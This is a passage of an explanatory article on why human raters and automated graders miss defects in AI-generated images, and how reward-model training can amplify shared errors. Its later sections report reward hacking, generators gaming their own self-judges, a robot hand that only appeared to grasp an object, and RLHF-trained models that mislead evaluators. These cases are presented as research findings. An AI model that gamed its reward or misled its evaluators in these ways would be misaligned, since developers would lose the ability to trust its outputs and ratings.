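The benefit disappeared as workers gained experience. Unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. On the difficult sentences, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made workers less accurate. A developer would therefore need to retest the assistance as graders improve.

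These results are about text, and the recorded answers came from other, more careful human raters. For images, evidence might be an enlarged view of each hand, the source table next to a chart, or the lines from a shadow test. But a box around one hand suggests to raters that something is wrong with it. A developer could reduce this bias by enlarging every hand, including those the model classifies as correct.

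### Recording the unaided rating first

Another remedy is to have raters commit to a judgment before they see the hint. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The developer can also compare the ratings from before and after the hint to see how often hints change people's answers.

In the hypothetical example, suppose raters search the image before seeing the model's highlights, as carefully as they would if no highlights were coming. Once they see the highlights, they can add defects but not remove any they have already reported. They still catch 60% of the defects that the model fails to highlight, compared with 30% when the highlights are there from the start. Three raters together then miss 1.3% of all defects instead of 6.9%.

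This advantage would shrink if raters rushed the first search because they knew help was coming, or if the model tended to miss the same defects as people. Raters can't withdraw a report, so their early false alarms would remain and the developer would need someone to review them.

People can still trust the AI too much after making their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw an AI system's output and then reconsidered. When they changed a rating, they gave several reasons about equally often, including that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

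A developer can use planted defects and some deliberately wrong hints to check whether the changes raters make after seeing a model's hints are helpful or harmful. If raters often find a highlighted defect that they missed the first time, the hints are useful. If they often withdraw a correct report because the model didn't highlight the defect, or add a false one because it highlighted a region without defects, the first ratings are safer to use.

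## When does an automated check make different errors from people?

An automated check can catch defects that human raters miss, depending on how it works, what it learned from people, and whose answers developers used to test it.

### Types of automated check

Text recognition software reads the writing in an image, and a program then compares the result with the requested wording. The usual score is the word error rate:

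WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words requested. If a sign should read "Pink Bear Ahead" but reads "Pink Baer Ahead", the rate is 1/3. Extra words can push it above 1. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) used this rate to score six image models, although people transcribed the signs. DALL-E 3 had a rate of 4.25 on the prompts that tested every skill at once.

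The comparison is exact, so any mistake comes from reading the text. Some text recognition software favors common words when letters are unclear, so it could read "Baer" as "Bear". A hurried rater could make the same mistake.

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognizes, and a program counts the boxes or compares their positions. Detectors learn from images in which people marked and named the objects, so they use those people's categories and may repeat some of their mistakes. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque took the objects for their prompts from COCO, a widely used collection of labeled photographs. A detector trained only on COCO's categories can count people and dogs, but not fingers.

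*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image models follow prompts that contain "not". In one example, a horse must not be behind a computer mouse. A detector finds both objects, a second program traces their outlines, and depth estimation software predicts how far each is from the camera. If the distances are too similar, the check reports neither "in front of" nor "behind", and the image passes. Of the depth statements with "not" that passed, 55.5% passed only for this reason.

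Depth estimation software has a single view of the scene, so it could make the same mistake as the people who judged OpenAI's robot hand.

If an AI model made a chart by writing code, a program can check the chart against its data without any visual judgment. It reads the plotted values from the code and compares them with the requested ones, so the sine illusion can't affect the result. But if the table of requested values is wrong, the program and the raters will both accept a wrong chart. The program also won't detect a label that covers a bar, because the overlap appears only in the finished drawing. If the chart exists only as an image, software has to extract the values from the pixels and may misread them.

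A vision-language model can answer questions about almost anything in an image, including properties no specialized tool can measure. It may also reproduce people's false beliefs, because it learns largely from text and captions that people wrote. If that text often repeats the misconception about the seasons, the model could pass the same faulty diagram that the raters passed.

### Measuring shared errors

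Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a measure called error consistency in 2020 to compare the mistakes of people and image-recognition programs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. The other term, c_exp, is the share that their accuracies alone predict. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂,

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it compares right and wrong answers instead of labels, so an analyst needs to know the correct answers. A κ of 0 means that errors coincide as often as the accuracies predict, a positive κ means more often, and a negative κ less often.

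The earlier batch of 1,000 images contains 400 defects, of which a typical rater finds 290. The table below compares three hypothetical checks that each find 240 of the defects. They are equally accurate on the defects, so c_exp is 0.545 for all three (0.725 × 0.6 + 0.275 × 0.4).

| Defects that the check finds | Found by rater and check | Error consistency on defects | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
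| 60% of obvious ones, 60% of subtle ones | 174 | 0 | 44 |
| 80% of obvious ones, no subtle ones | 228 | 0.59 | 98 |
| 50% of obvious ones, 90% of subtle ones | 147 | −0.30 | 17 |

The rater and the check that is best at subtle defects together miss 17 defects, while the rater and the check that finds only obvious defects miss 98. A developer who compared only the checks' detection rates would have no reason to prefer one of them.

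The developer should calculate κ separately for defective and sound images, because a difference in difficulty between the two can look like a small shared error. Suppose the rater and the first check in the table each wrongly flag 5% of the sound images, independently of each other. Over the whole batch, κ would be 0.14 instead of 0, because both are more accurate on sound images than on defective ones.

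A low κ doesn't show that a check is useful, since a coin toss would also score about 0. The measure can also mislead when a question has more than two possible answers. If a hand has five fingers, a rater who counts four and a detector that counts six are both wrong, so the formula treats them as consistent, even though their different answers would have alerted the developer to a problem.

### Estimating the defects that nobody found

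Ecologists have a method for estimating totals they can't count, called capture–recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch already have marks. A developer can apply the same idea to defects. If raters find n₁ defects, a check finds n₂, and both find m of the same ones, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose a rater finds 290 defects and an automated check finds 240, of which the rater also found 174, or 72.5%. If the rater found 72.5% of all the defects too, the total is 290/0.725 = 400. This estimate is correct because the check finds obvious and subtle defects equally often.

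The check that finds only obvious defects found 240, and the rater found 228 of those, or 95%, so the estimated total is 290/0.95, or about 305. The developer would conclude that almost all the defects had been found, although 98 remain. The check that is best at subtle defects gives an estimate of 473, which is too high.

The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the mistake, because a shared error makes the estimate look more precise. With the standard formula, the correct estimate of 400 has a 95% margin of about 20, while the wrong estimate of 305 has a margin of about 4. The margin shrinks because, in the formula, a large overlap implies that few defects are left.

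A developer also has to confirm the flags before using them. If the rater and the first check each wrongly flag 30 sound images, independently of each other, few of these false alarms will coincide. The rater and the check would then have 320 and 270 flags, with about 175.5 in common, and the estimate would rise from 400 to 492.

Unlike error consistency, capture–recapture doesn't require the developer to know which defects both the raters and the check missed. But it assumes that the two find defects independently, and the overlap between their findings can't confirm this. The assumption is more plausible when the check works very differently from human vision, but it may still be false. For example, a small shape can be hard for both a detector and a person to recognize.

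### Blind spots of vision-language models

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested vision-language models as graders by planting errors in good outputs. To test grading of generated images, they had one of Google's Gemini models create an image for each of 750 prompts. Another Gemini model wrote instructions for adding an error, such as a shadow that points toward the light or a misspelled shop sign, and the image model made the edit. People then compared the two versions and decided whether the change was a subtle but meaningful error.

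The full collection has over 4,000 altered outputs, including text answers about images. The graders were Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. When a model scored one output at a time, Khan and colleagues counted an error as undetected if the altered version got the same score as the original. In some cases, models missed more than half of the errors. They did worse on generated images than on text answers and had particular trouble with fine visual details, combinations of objects and attributes, and physical plausibility. More reasoning did not consistently improve detection.

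Models sometimes described an error in their explanation but did not lower the score, so a developer could catch some of these errors by reading the explanations. Models were most reliable when they compared the altered version directly with the original, but in ordinary grading there is usually no correct version of the same image to compare against.

People also have trouble judging some kinds of physical plausibility, such as shadows, so people and automated checks could miss the same defects. The experiment by Khan and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because the people who reviewed the errors saw both versions of each image and could recognize errors they might have missed in a single image. They would probably have left out any errors they couldn't see even when comparing the two versions.

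*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a different weakness. When a familiar object had been altered, such as a three-stripe logo with a fourth stripe added, models often miscounted its parts and tended to give the usual number. A person who counts the stripes one by one would probably notice the fourth, but a person who relies on memory could make the same mistake, as in the experiments with Pikachu's tail.

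### The effect of the question

The same model can miss very different numbers of defects depending on what a developer asks it. In *TerraVis*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to look for things that could not exist or happen in the real world, such as malformed bodies, floating objects and impossible reflections. When they asked it to rate each image's overall plausibility from 1 to 5, it gave nearly every image a high score. On one set of prompts, it gave the same score to every image from three of the five image models.

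Fu and colleagues then described 18 types of error and asked GPT-5.5 to look for all of them at once. On two sets of prompts, it flagged 15% and 20% of the images that most human raters had called defective. When they asked about each type separately, it flagged 52% and 48%. A developer who used only the general question could have blamed the model for a weakness that came largely from the instructions.

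The wording of a question can also cause errors. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on prompts such as "a non-wooden bench". They asked either whether the bench was wooden or whether it was non-wooden, and counted the opposite answer as correct for the negative question. With the negative wording, the models' agreement with the human majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell by between 0.013 and 0.188. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reversed its answer only 41% of the time when the question was reversed, so it often contradicted itself.

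The human annotators answered only the positive version, so they could not have made this mistake. A developer might therefore find that the model and the annotators make different errors, but the difference wouldn't help catch defects. The detector-based software avoids the problem because it applies a rule to the image instead of answering a written question.

### Do several AI graders make the same errors?

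A developer might use several AI graders and trust them when they agree. To test how much the choice of grader mattered, Fu and colleagues put the 18 questions to GPT-5.5 and four other vision-language models. They compared how the graders ranked five image models using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Five image models form ten pairs, so a τ of 0.80 means that two graders disagree about one pair.

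GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 31B disagreed about one pair on each set of prompts. The other three graders also disagreed with one another about at most one pair, although their scores matched human ratings less well. If human ratings are a good guide here, these three agreed closely on less accurate rankings.

Graders from different developers can give the same results. On one set of prompts, the smaller version of Google's Gemma 4 ranked the five image models in the same order as one of Alibaba's Qwen models did, but disagreed with the larger version of Gemma 4 about the order of two pairs. These rankings are limited evidence of shared errors, because graders can make different mistakes on individual images and still produce the same ranking.

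### Where people and software look

Software and people may make different errors if they rely on different parts of an image. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, showed 100 people a set of 52 AI-generated images and asked them to click on one or two places in each that revealed how it was made. The participants also explained their choices. The researchers then compared the clicks with heat maps of the areas that most influenced programs trained to recognize AI-generated images.

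The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 0 when two heat maps don't overlap and 1 when they have the same pattern. Poletti and colleagues tried 16 ways of making the software's heat maps and reported the best average match for each type of reason people gave.

| Reason people gave | Best average similarity |
|---|---|
| Texture and details | 0.38 |
| Shape and appearance | 0.38 |
| Perspective and lights | 0.29 |
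| Nonsensical text | 0.22 |
| Background | 0.18 |

The overlap was highest in images without people. When an image contained a person, participants clicked on that person about 70% of the time, usually on the face or hands. Similarly, participants in Kamali and colleagues' study mentioned anatomy far more often than objects that could not work.

People and software that look at different parts of an image may find different defects, but the difference in where they look doesn't prove that they do. A person and a program could both examine a hand and miss its sixth finger. They could also examine different flaws and both correctly conclude that an image is AI-generated. The programs in this study were trained to recognize AI-generated images, not to find factual errors, so their heat maps may not resemble those of a program that checks a picture's contents.

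### A test for a common blind spot

In *SR-Prominence*, Molodetskikh, Malyshev and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether several programs miss the same flaws. They studied super-resolution software, which enlarges a small image and fills in the missing detail. It can produce false textures, garbled text and distorted faces. They used several automated methods to find such flaws, then checked for flaws that none of the methods found.

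For this test, Molodetskikh and colleagues used flaws that people had marked without help from the software, 307 from one collection and 114 from another. They counted a flaw as missed if the automated methods together covered no more than half of its area. By this standard, the methods missed 1.0% of the flaws in the first collection and 8.8% in the second. They found no single type of flaw that stood out among the few misses, and they conclude that the methods have no large common blind spot.

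But the test included only flaws that at least half of viewers had noticed, so it can reveal flaws that people see and software misses, but not flaws that both miss. The researchers also used the first collection's 307 flaws to set the sensitivity of most of the methods, which probably improved the result for that collection. The 8.8% from the second collection is therefore more informative.

In the first collection, laboratory annotators marked another 286 regions as flawed where fewer than half of viewers noticed a flaw, even with the region highlighted. Either the viewers missed real flaws or the annotators marked acceptable areas. If researchers established which of these regions were wrong, running the automated methods on them could show whether software catches the flaws that most people miss.

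Molodetskikh and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to rank flaws by how many viewers noticed them, and trained a new method to predict that number. This makes sense for judging how good an image looks, but if the goal is to check factual correctness, the same training would teach a method to give low scores to errors that people overlook.

### Scoring a check against the majority

Developers often measure an automated check's accuracy by comparing its judgments with the majority judgment of human raters. This method can't show whether the check catches defects that people miss, because correctly flagging a defect that most raters missed counts as an error.

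In the batch of 1,000 images, 400 have defects, but a large panel's majority flags only the 300 with obvious defects and misses the 100 with subtle ones. A perfect check flags all 400. If the majority's labels are treated as correct, the perfect check's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is only 75%, while a check that flags the same 300 images as the panel has a precision of 100%. Both appear to have a detection rate of 100%, so the developer would choose the second check, which finds no defects that the panel missed.

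Fu and colleagues compared TerraVis with the majority of three raters per image in this way. The table below shows how their judgments overlapped on two sets of prompts, COCO-T2I and GenAI-Bench. The overlaps are calculated from the precision and detection rates reported in the paper.

| | COCO-T2I | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| TerraVis and raters both found a defect | 25% | 34% |
| Only the raters found a defect | 23% | 36% |
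| Only TerraVis found a defect | 8% | 4% |
| Neither found a defect | 43% | 26% |

The raters graded about 500 images from COCO-T2I and 4,000 from GenAI-Bench, so TerraVis flagged roughly 40 COCO-T2I images and 165 GenAI-Bench images that the raters did not. Each of these flags counts as a false alarm in its published precision of 75.8% on COCO-T2I and 89.1% on GenAI-Bench.

At least one of TerraVis's apparent false alarms was probably correct. TerraVis flagged an image of an open book whose pages were filled with meaningless marks instead of letters. The three raters gave the image scores of 3, 5 and 5, and Fu and colleagues say all three overlooked the defect. But the rater who gave the 3 may have noticed the marks or something else, because the instructions reserved that score for images with several minor defects. Either way, the majority passed the image, so flagging it lowered TerraVis's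 precision.

### Many disagreements are the software's mistakes

When software disagrees with people, the software is sometimes wrong. In another image that Fu and colleagues describe, TerraVis reported a strange coil of fur on a cat's back, but all three raters gave the image full marks. The researchers consider this a likely false alarm. TerraVis also passed a picture of children with distorted hands and arms, to which all three raters gave the lowest score. The researchers inspected that picture and confirmed that the raters were right.

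The table suggests that missed defects were the larger problem for TerraVis. Only the raters reported a defect in 36% of the GenAI-Bench images, nine times as many as only TerraVis did. Some of these may be false alarms, but the raters would have to be wrong about hundreds of images for TerraVis to have a high detection rate, so its low rate is probably due mostly to its own mistakes.

Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque had similar trouble with a vision-language model. Their software used a detector, depth estimation and outlines to check counts, positions and sizes, and used Qwen3-VL to check colors, emotions and "cohesiveness". An image fails on cohesiveness if it has missing or extra body parts, incomplete objects or impossible arrangements. The model's agreement with people on cohesiveness rarely exceeded 70%, even after they changed the instructions and had it examine objects individually.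 They concluded that human judgment remained important and used human annotations for their main results.

The annotators agreed closely on cohesiveness, with an average kappa of at least 0.90 for every image model in the hardest test. But they could see from the file names which model had made each image, and Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque acknowledge that this could bias subjective judgments. If annotators expected one model to make more mistakes than another, they might agree more with one another and less with the software. Most of them knew little about the models, so this is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement with the software.

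### When the majority also sets the thresholds

Human judgments can influence a check even before its final test. For example, Elfatairy and colleagues had to decide how large a difference in distance should count as "behind". They set such thresholds using 140 images on which the human majority was clear. These 140 were among the 600 images they used to measure the software's agreement with people.

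Choosing images with a clear majority makes sense if most disagreements come from carelessness or ambiguous pictures, but a shared error also produces a clear majority. If most annotators misjudged which of two objects was closer, the developer would adjust the threshold to reproduce their mistake, making the software less accurate even as it agreed with people more often.

On the 600 images, the software had a kappa of 0.72 with the majority of three annotators. A single annotator had an average kappa of 0.66 with the other two. Elfatairy and colleagues caution that the higher kappa doesn't mean the software is more reliable than a person, partly because a majority of three is a steadier standard than the answers of two people.

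The software passed 46 images that the human majority rejected, and rejected 31 that the majority accepted. Elfatairy and colleagues conclude from the small number of wrong rejections that the software is not too strict and that the image models' failures are real. This is plausible, since most of the questions concern simple properties such as color and position. But they treat the majority's answer as correct for all 31 images, and the software may have been right about some of them.

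### Settling disagreements by measurement

A developer can avoid this circularity by settling each disagreement with a method that neither the raters nor the check used, such as marking and counting fingers, comparing a chart with its data, or testing shadows with lines and wedges.

Settling every disagreement is practical when there are few. In the experiment by Elfatairy and colleagues, the software and the majority disagreed on 77 of the 600 images, or 13%. TerraVis and its raters disagreed on roughly 31% of the images from COCO-T2I and 40% of those from GenAI-Bench. With that many disagreements, a developer might have to settle only a random sample.

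The reviewer shouldn't know whether the raters or the software flagged the image, because that could affect the decision. Some disputes will remain matters of judgment because no simple measurement can settle them, such as whether a coil of fur is an extra tail or just the result of an unusual pose. An enlarged view and photographs of real cats could help in that case.

If a developer reviews only the cases where the raters and the check disagree, both will look better than they are. In the earlier hypothetical, where the check finds only obvious defects, the rater finds 290 defects, the check finds 240, and together they find 302. After a reviewer confirms these, the rater appears to have found 290 of 302 defects, or 96%. The true detection rate is 72.5%, because the rater and the check both missed another 98 defects, which therefore were never reviewed.

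To find those 98 defects, the developer has to examine some of the images that both the rater and the check passed. If each wrongly flags 5% of the sound images, independently of the other, they both pass about 640 images, of which 15% are defective. A random sample of 100 of these would contain about 15 defects. The 95% confidence interval for the defective share would then run from about 9% to 24%, or roughly 55 to 150 defects among the 640 images. Even this wide range would show the developer that the raters' apparent detection rate of 96% was far too high.

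The developer has to measure the sample with a method that can detect subtle defects. Another ordinary rater looking at the same 100 images would also pass about 95% of the subtle defects.

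## What happens when a model is trained on ratings that share an error?

An error that raters share can pass through a reward model into a generator's images. This can happen when the developer adjusts the generator so that its images score higher, or when the developer has an unchanged generator make several candidates for each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### How a shared error becomes a score

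Suppose a developer shows raters two diagrams of the seasons that look equally good. One is correct, and the other shows Earth nearest the Sun in the northern summer. The error looks right to most raters, and 80% of them choose the faulty diagram.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap Δ between the faulty diagram and the correct one has to predict this share:

0.8 = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

Δ = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

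The reward model therefore scores the faulty diagram 1.39 points higher. If 80% of raters had chosen the correct diagram, that diagram would have scored 1.39 points higher instead.

Collecting more votes narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. With n independent votes and a share p for the faulty diagram, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). If p is 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.88 with 100 votes and from 1.34 to 1.44 with 10,000.

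More votes can still improve a reward model overall, because they reduce random error and cover more kinds of image. Ban and colleagues trained generators with reward models that had learned from different numbers of Arena votes. An AI judge preferred the trained generator's images to the original generator's in 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model used about 10,000 votes, and in 64.2% when it used about 5.6 million. These figures don't show whether the errors voters share became less common.

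### How selection multiplies a defect

Suppose 10% of a generator's candidates have a defect that always raises the score above that of any sound candidate. If the developer keeps the best of eight candidates, the result is defective whenever at least one of the eight is:

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

With 16 candidates, the figure is 81%. A smaller advantage also has a large effect. If the defect adds 1.39 points to scores that otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of eight candidates is defective about 34% of the time.

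Adjusting the generator works in a similar way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward model of this kind, usually with a limit on how far the model can move from its original version. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyze the ideal result, in which training multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(βr), where r is the output's score and β is the strength of training, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

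If a defect adds ln 4 to the score and makes no other difference, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of a defect by 4, which raises the share of defective images from 10% to 31%. The share rises to 64% with β = 2 and to 88% with β = 3.

Shapira and colleagues study language models that agree with users' false beliefs. They prove that training makes a behavior more common exactly when outputs with that behavior have a higher average value of e^(βr) than outputs without it, where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favors high rewards. This condition doesn't depend on the kind of output. In their experiments, reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts that contained a mistake. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

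### Defects that raters neither notice nor reward

Some defects don't affect votes, because raters neither notice them nor like anything that comes with them. The reward model then gives images with and without these defects the same score. Training can still make these defects a larger share of the output by removing the defects that raters do notice.

In the earlier batch of 1,000 images, 300 had obvious defects and 100 had subtle ones. Suppose the developer keeps the images that one rater passed and trains the generator until its new images have the same mix.

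| | Original images | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Images with obvious defects | 30% | 2% |
| Images with subtle defects | 10% | 14% |
| All defective images | 40% | 16% |
| Images that a rater flags | 32% | 7% |
| Detection rate, all defects | 72.5% | 17% |

The generator now makes fewer than half as many defective images, but the developer's earlier measurements of the raters no longer apply. If the developer uses the old detection rate of 72.5% and the false alarm rate of 5% to correct the new flag rate of 7%, they will estimate that about 3% of images are defective, when the true share is 16%.

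### Training on what raters can see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened. In its model, each outcome has a true value G. A person sees some evidence about the outcome, forms a belief about what might have happened, and estimates the value by averaging G over those possibilities. The person then chooses between two outcomes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using these estimates instead of the true values.

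Standard training treats the votes as if the person had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons the model learns the person's estimate, G_obs, instead of G.

For example, suppose a correct label on a diagram is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Raters who can't read a blurred label assume there is an 80% chance that it is correct, so they value it at 0.8. If the generator can't spell the word, training will favor a blurred label over a legible misspelling.

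Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define an outcome's overestimation error as the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. A trained model shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference model if its average overestimation error is larger and its outcomes look better to people. The definition doesn't require any intent to deceive.

Training can also go wrong when raters are too skeptical. Suppose the generator writes small, correct labels, but raters trust them so little that they value the diagram at 0.3. If the generator enlarges the labels until they cover part of the drawing, raters can read them and value the diagram at 0.7, which is now its true value. The average underestimation error (the amount by which G exceeds G_obs) falls, but so does the true value. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

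They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if the same outcome always produces the same evidence, people choose as the assumed model of human choice describes, and training finds an AI model that looks as good as possible to them. The proof also requires that this trained model is not truly optimal, and that the truly optimal model it is compared with looks worse to people.

The proof rests on a simple equation for the averages:

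apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Choosing the highest-rated model instead of the one that is actually best raises the rating but lowers the true quality. The rating therefore overestimates quality by more, or underestimates it by less.

A rater can see all of a still image, so the theory applies to images only if "evidence" means the details a rater notices. The theory also assumes that people would value an outcome correctly if they knew everything about it. This assumption holds for raters who overlook a missing finger, but not for raters who see a bicycle's chain clearly and believe it should go around both wheels.

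### Can a developer correct for what raters miss?

If the developer knows what raters believe when they see each kind of evidence, training can account for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that the votes then determine the true values up to a constant and an "ambiguity". This consists of differences in value that average out over the raters' beliefs and so don't affect any vote. In some situations there is no ambiguity, and small mistakes about the raters' beliefs then cause only small errors in the estimated values.

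They tested the idea with simulated raters who judged an AI agent's software installations from its logs. Standard training did not find the best behavior in any of the four cases. Training that modeled the raters' beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of those three to luck because the votes hadn't fully determined the values.

This method would be harder to apply to images because the developer would have to know what raters believe about details they haven't noticed, and those beliefs may differ from person to person. The method also assumes that the learning system has access to the true outcome. A reward model that can't detect a missing finger can't lower the score for it, even if the developer knows exactly how large the penalty should be.

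Lang and colleagues also mention combining many cheap judgments based on partial evidence with a few expensive ones based on full evidence. For images, the expensive judgments could come from measuring a sample with the tools described earlier.

### Experiments with image generators

In several recent experiments, scores rose while the images got worse in other ways. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), Ban, Xie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score higher on HPSv3, a reward model trained on people's comparisons of about a million pairs of images. After 1,000 training steps, the HPSv3 score was 33% higher, but the score on a checklist of what each prompt requested was about 14% lower. A vision-language model answered the checklist questions, and in a separate test of 1,810 such questions, its answers matched a human annotator's 91.9% of the time.

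People could see at least some of the damage. In 63% of votes, they preferred images from a generator trained on both the checklist and a different preference model over those from the HPSv3 version.

Combining reward models didn't solve the problem. When the researchers trained the same generator on a weighted sum of four reward models, an AI judge preferred its images to the original generator's in only 38.2% of comparisons. They blame a bias toward attractive images that all four reward models share. Adding more reward models with that bias doesn't remove it, just as adding raters doesn't remove an error they all make.

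The later study by Ban and colleagues, which used Arena votes, also found that training on preferences alone kept raising the score after image quality had started to fall. Adding checklists helped, but an audit of 205 failures still found garbled text nobody had requested and photographic images where the prompt asked for an illustration. The researchers built detectors for both problems, but an audit like this won't lead to a detector for a defect that nobody notices.

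The final version of the image generator FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points in live voting on Arena, enough to win about 60% of votes against the original. This is good evidence that people preferred the new images, but weaker evidence that the images were more accurate, because the reward model was trained on votes from the same website. If both groups of voters shared an error, images that reflected it would be counted as improvements.

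Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at visible defects in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small generator, Janus-Pro-1B, with four different reward settings and found distorted objects and duplicated limbs under all of them. They also tested existing reward models on 202 pairs in which people had identified one image with such artifacts and one without. HPS, an earlier model related to HPSv3, gave the artifact-free image the higher score in 53% of pairs. The best existing reward model did so in 68%.

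These results show that reward models often fail to penalize defects that people can see. Hong and colleagues describe the defects mainly from sample images, so the results don't establish how much more common the defects became. On a separate benchmark, the trained generators even scored higher for realism than the original generator.

### Generators that grade themselves

Some models can both generate and interpret images, so a developer can train such a model using the scores it gives its own images as the reward. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) found that this raised the model's scores for its images while other measures of quality fell.

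They compared a judge that stayed fixed during training with one that shared the generator's changing parameters. Scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects, fell by 7.6 points with the fixed judge and 9.4 with the shared one. The images still looked coherent but departed from their prompts. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van.

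The shared judge also became worse at judging. The share of a fixed set of comparisons in which it scored the better image higher fell from about 81% to 63%. The fixed judge didn't change, but it became less useful as the generator's images changed. The correlation between its scores and those of three outside reward models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. A developer who validates an automated grader before training can't assume it will still be accurate afterward.

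Chen and Pan improved the results by holding the judge fixed after a short warm-up, scoring each image at several noise levels, and using the outside reward models to score about one image in 16. The GenEval score rose from 49.5 before training to 60.2, compared with 44.9 when they used a fixed judge and no outside scores. However, those three reward models had learned from human preferences, so they could share people's errors. The main experiments used automated measures of quality and no human raters.

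### Fooling the scorer or fooling people

In these experiments, the reported damage came mostly from weaknesses in automated scorers. People can notice a duplicated limb or a van in place of a truck, so a developer can find these problems by having people check the new images. But if training exploits an error that people share, human ratings rise along with the reward model's scores, and the developer needs an independent measurement to find that the images have become less accurate.

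There may be no published experiment that measures this second effect in image generation. None of the studies above tested whether training on human ratings increased a defect that people are known to miss. The closest case is OpenAI's robot hand, which only appeared to its evaluators to be grasping an object.

Research on text offers some evidence, but it is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators' error rate in judging a model's answers rose after the model's training, from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions about stories and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks.

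In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code behind these results. The training program cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the stories at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it. After they fixed these problems in one setting and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

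A direct test with images would be fairly simple. A developer could train a chart generator on human preferences, then compare the gaps between plotted lines with the source data before and after training. If the sine illusion affects those preferences, human approval should rise while the gaps become less accurate. The developer would need to measure about 1,000 charts from the model before training and 1,000 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in defective charts from 10% to 14%.

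### When an unseen defect matters

A defect that nobody sees may do no harm. If a café uses a generated street scene as wall art, an impossible reflection in a shop window matters only if someone notices it. For such a picture, the raters' approval is close to what the developer wants to measure, and correcting the reflection could waste effort or make the picture less attractive.

This argument depends on viewers using the image in the same way as the raters. A rater may spend less than a minute on an image that a customer will see every day. Viewers may also know more than the raters. Readers of a cycling magazine, for example, are more likely than most people to notice a misplaced chain.

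An error that looks plausible to every rater causes problems when someone acts on the detail. A machinist who follows an engineering drawing will cut a part to the marked dimension, even if the number is wrong. A student may learn the wrong name for an artery from a medical diagram, and researchers may use wrong values from a scientific figure in their own calculations. Such errors can be especially harmful in teaching, because readers who share the misconception will take the diagram as confirmation.

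For these uses, the developer can add a penalty for the defect to the reward. In the example where the defect adds 1.39 points, a penalty of 1.39 would keep training from making the defect more common, and a larger penalty would make it less common. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction for agreement with false beliefs. This kind of correction requires a reliable way to detect the defect, and a reward model trained on the raters' votes can't provide that if the raters didn't see the defect.

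Another option is to create training pairs by damaging part of an image, so the correct choice doesn't depend on anyone's perception. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) describes a related method for human bodies. It uses masks to mark the degraded regions and concentrates training on them. As with planted defects in a rater test, training on damaged images can only teach the generator to avoid the kinds of damage the developer thought to include.
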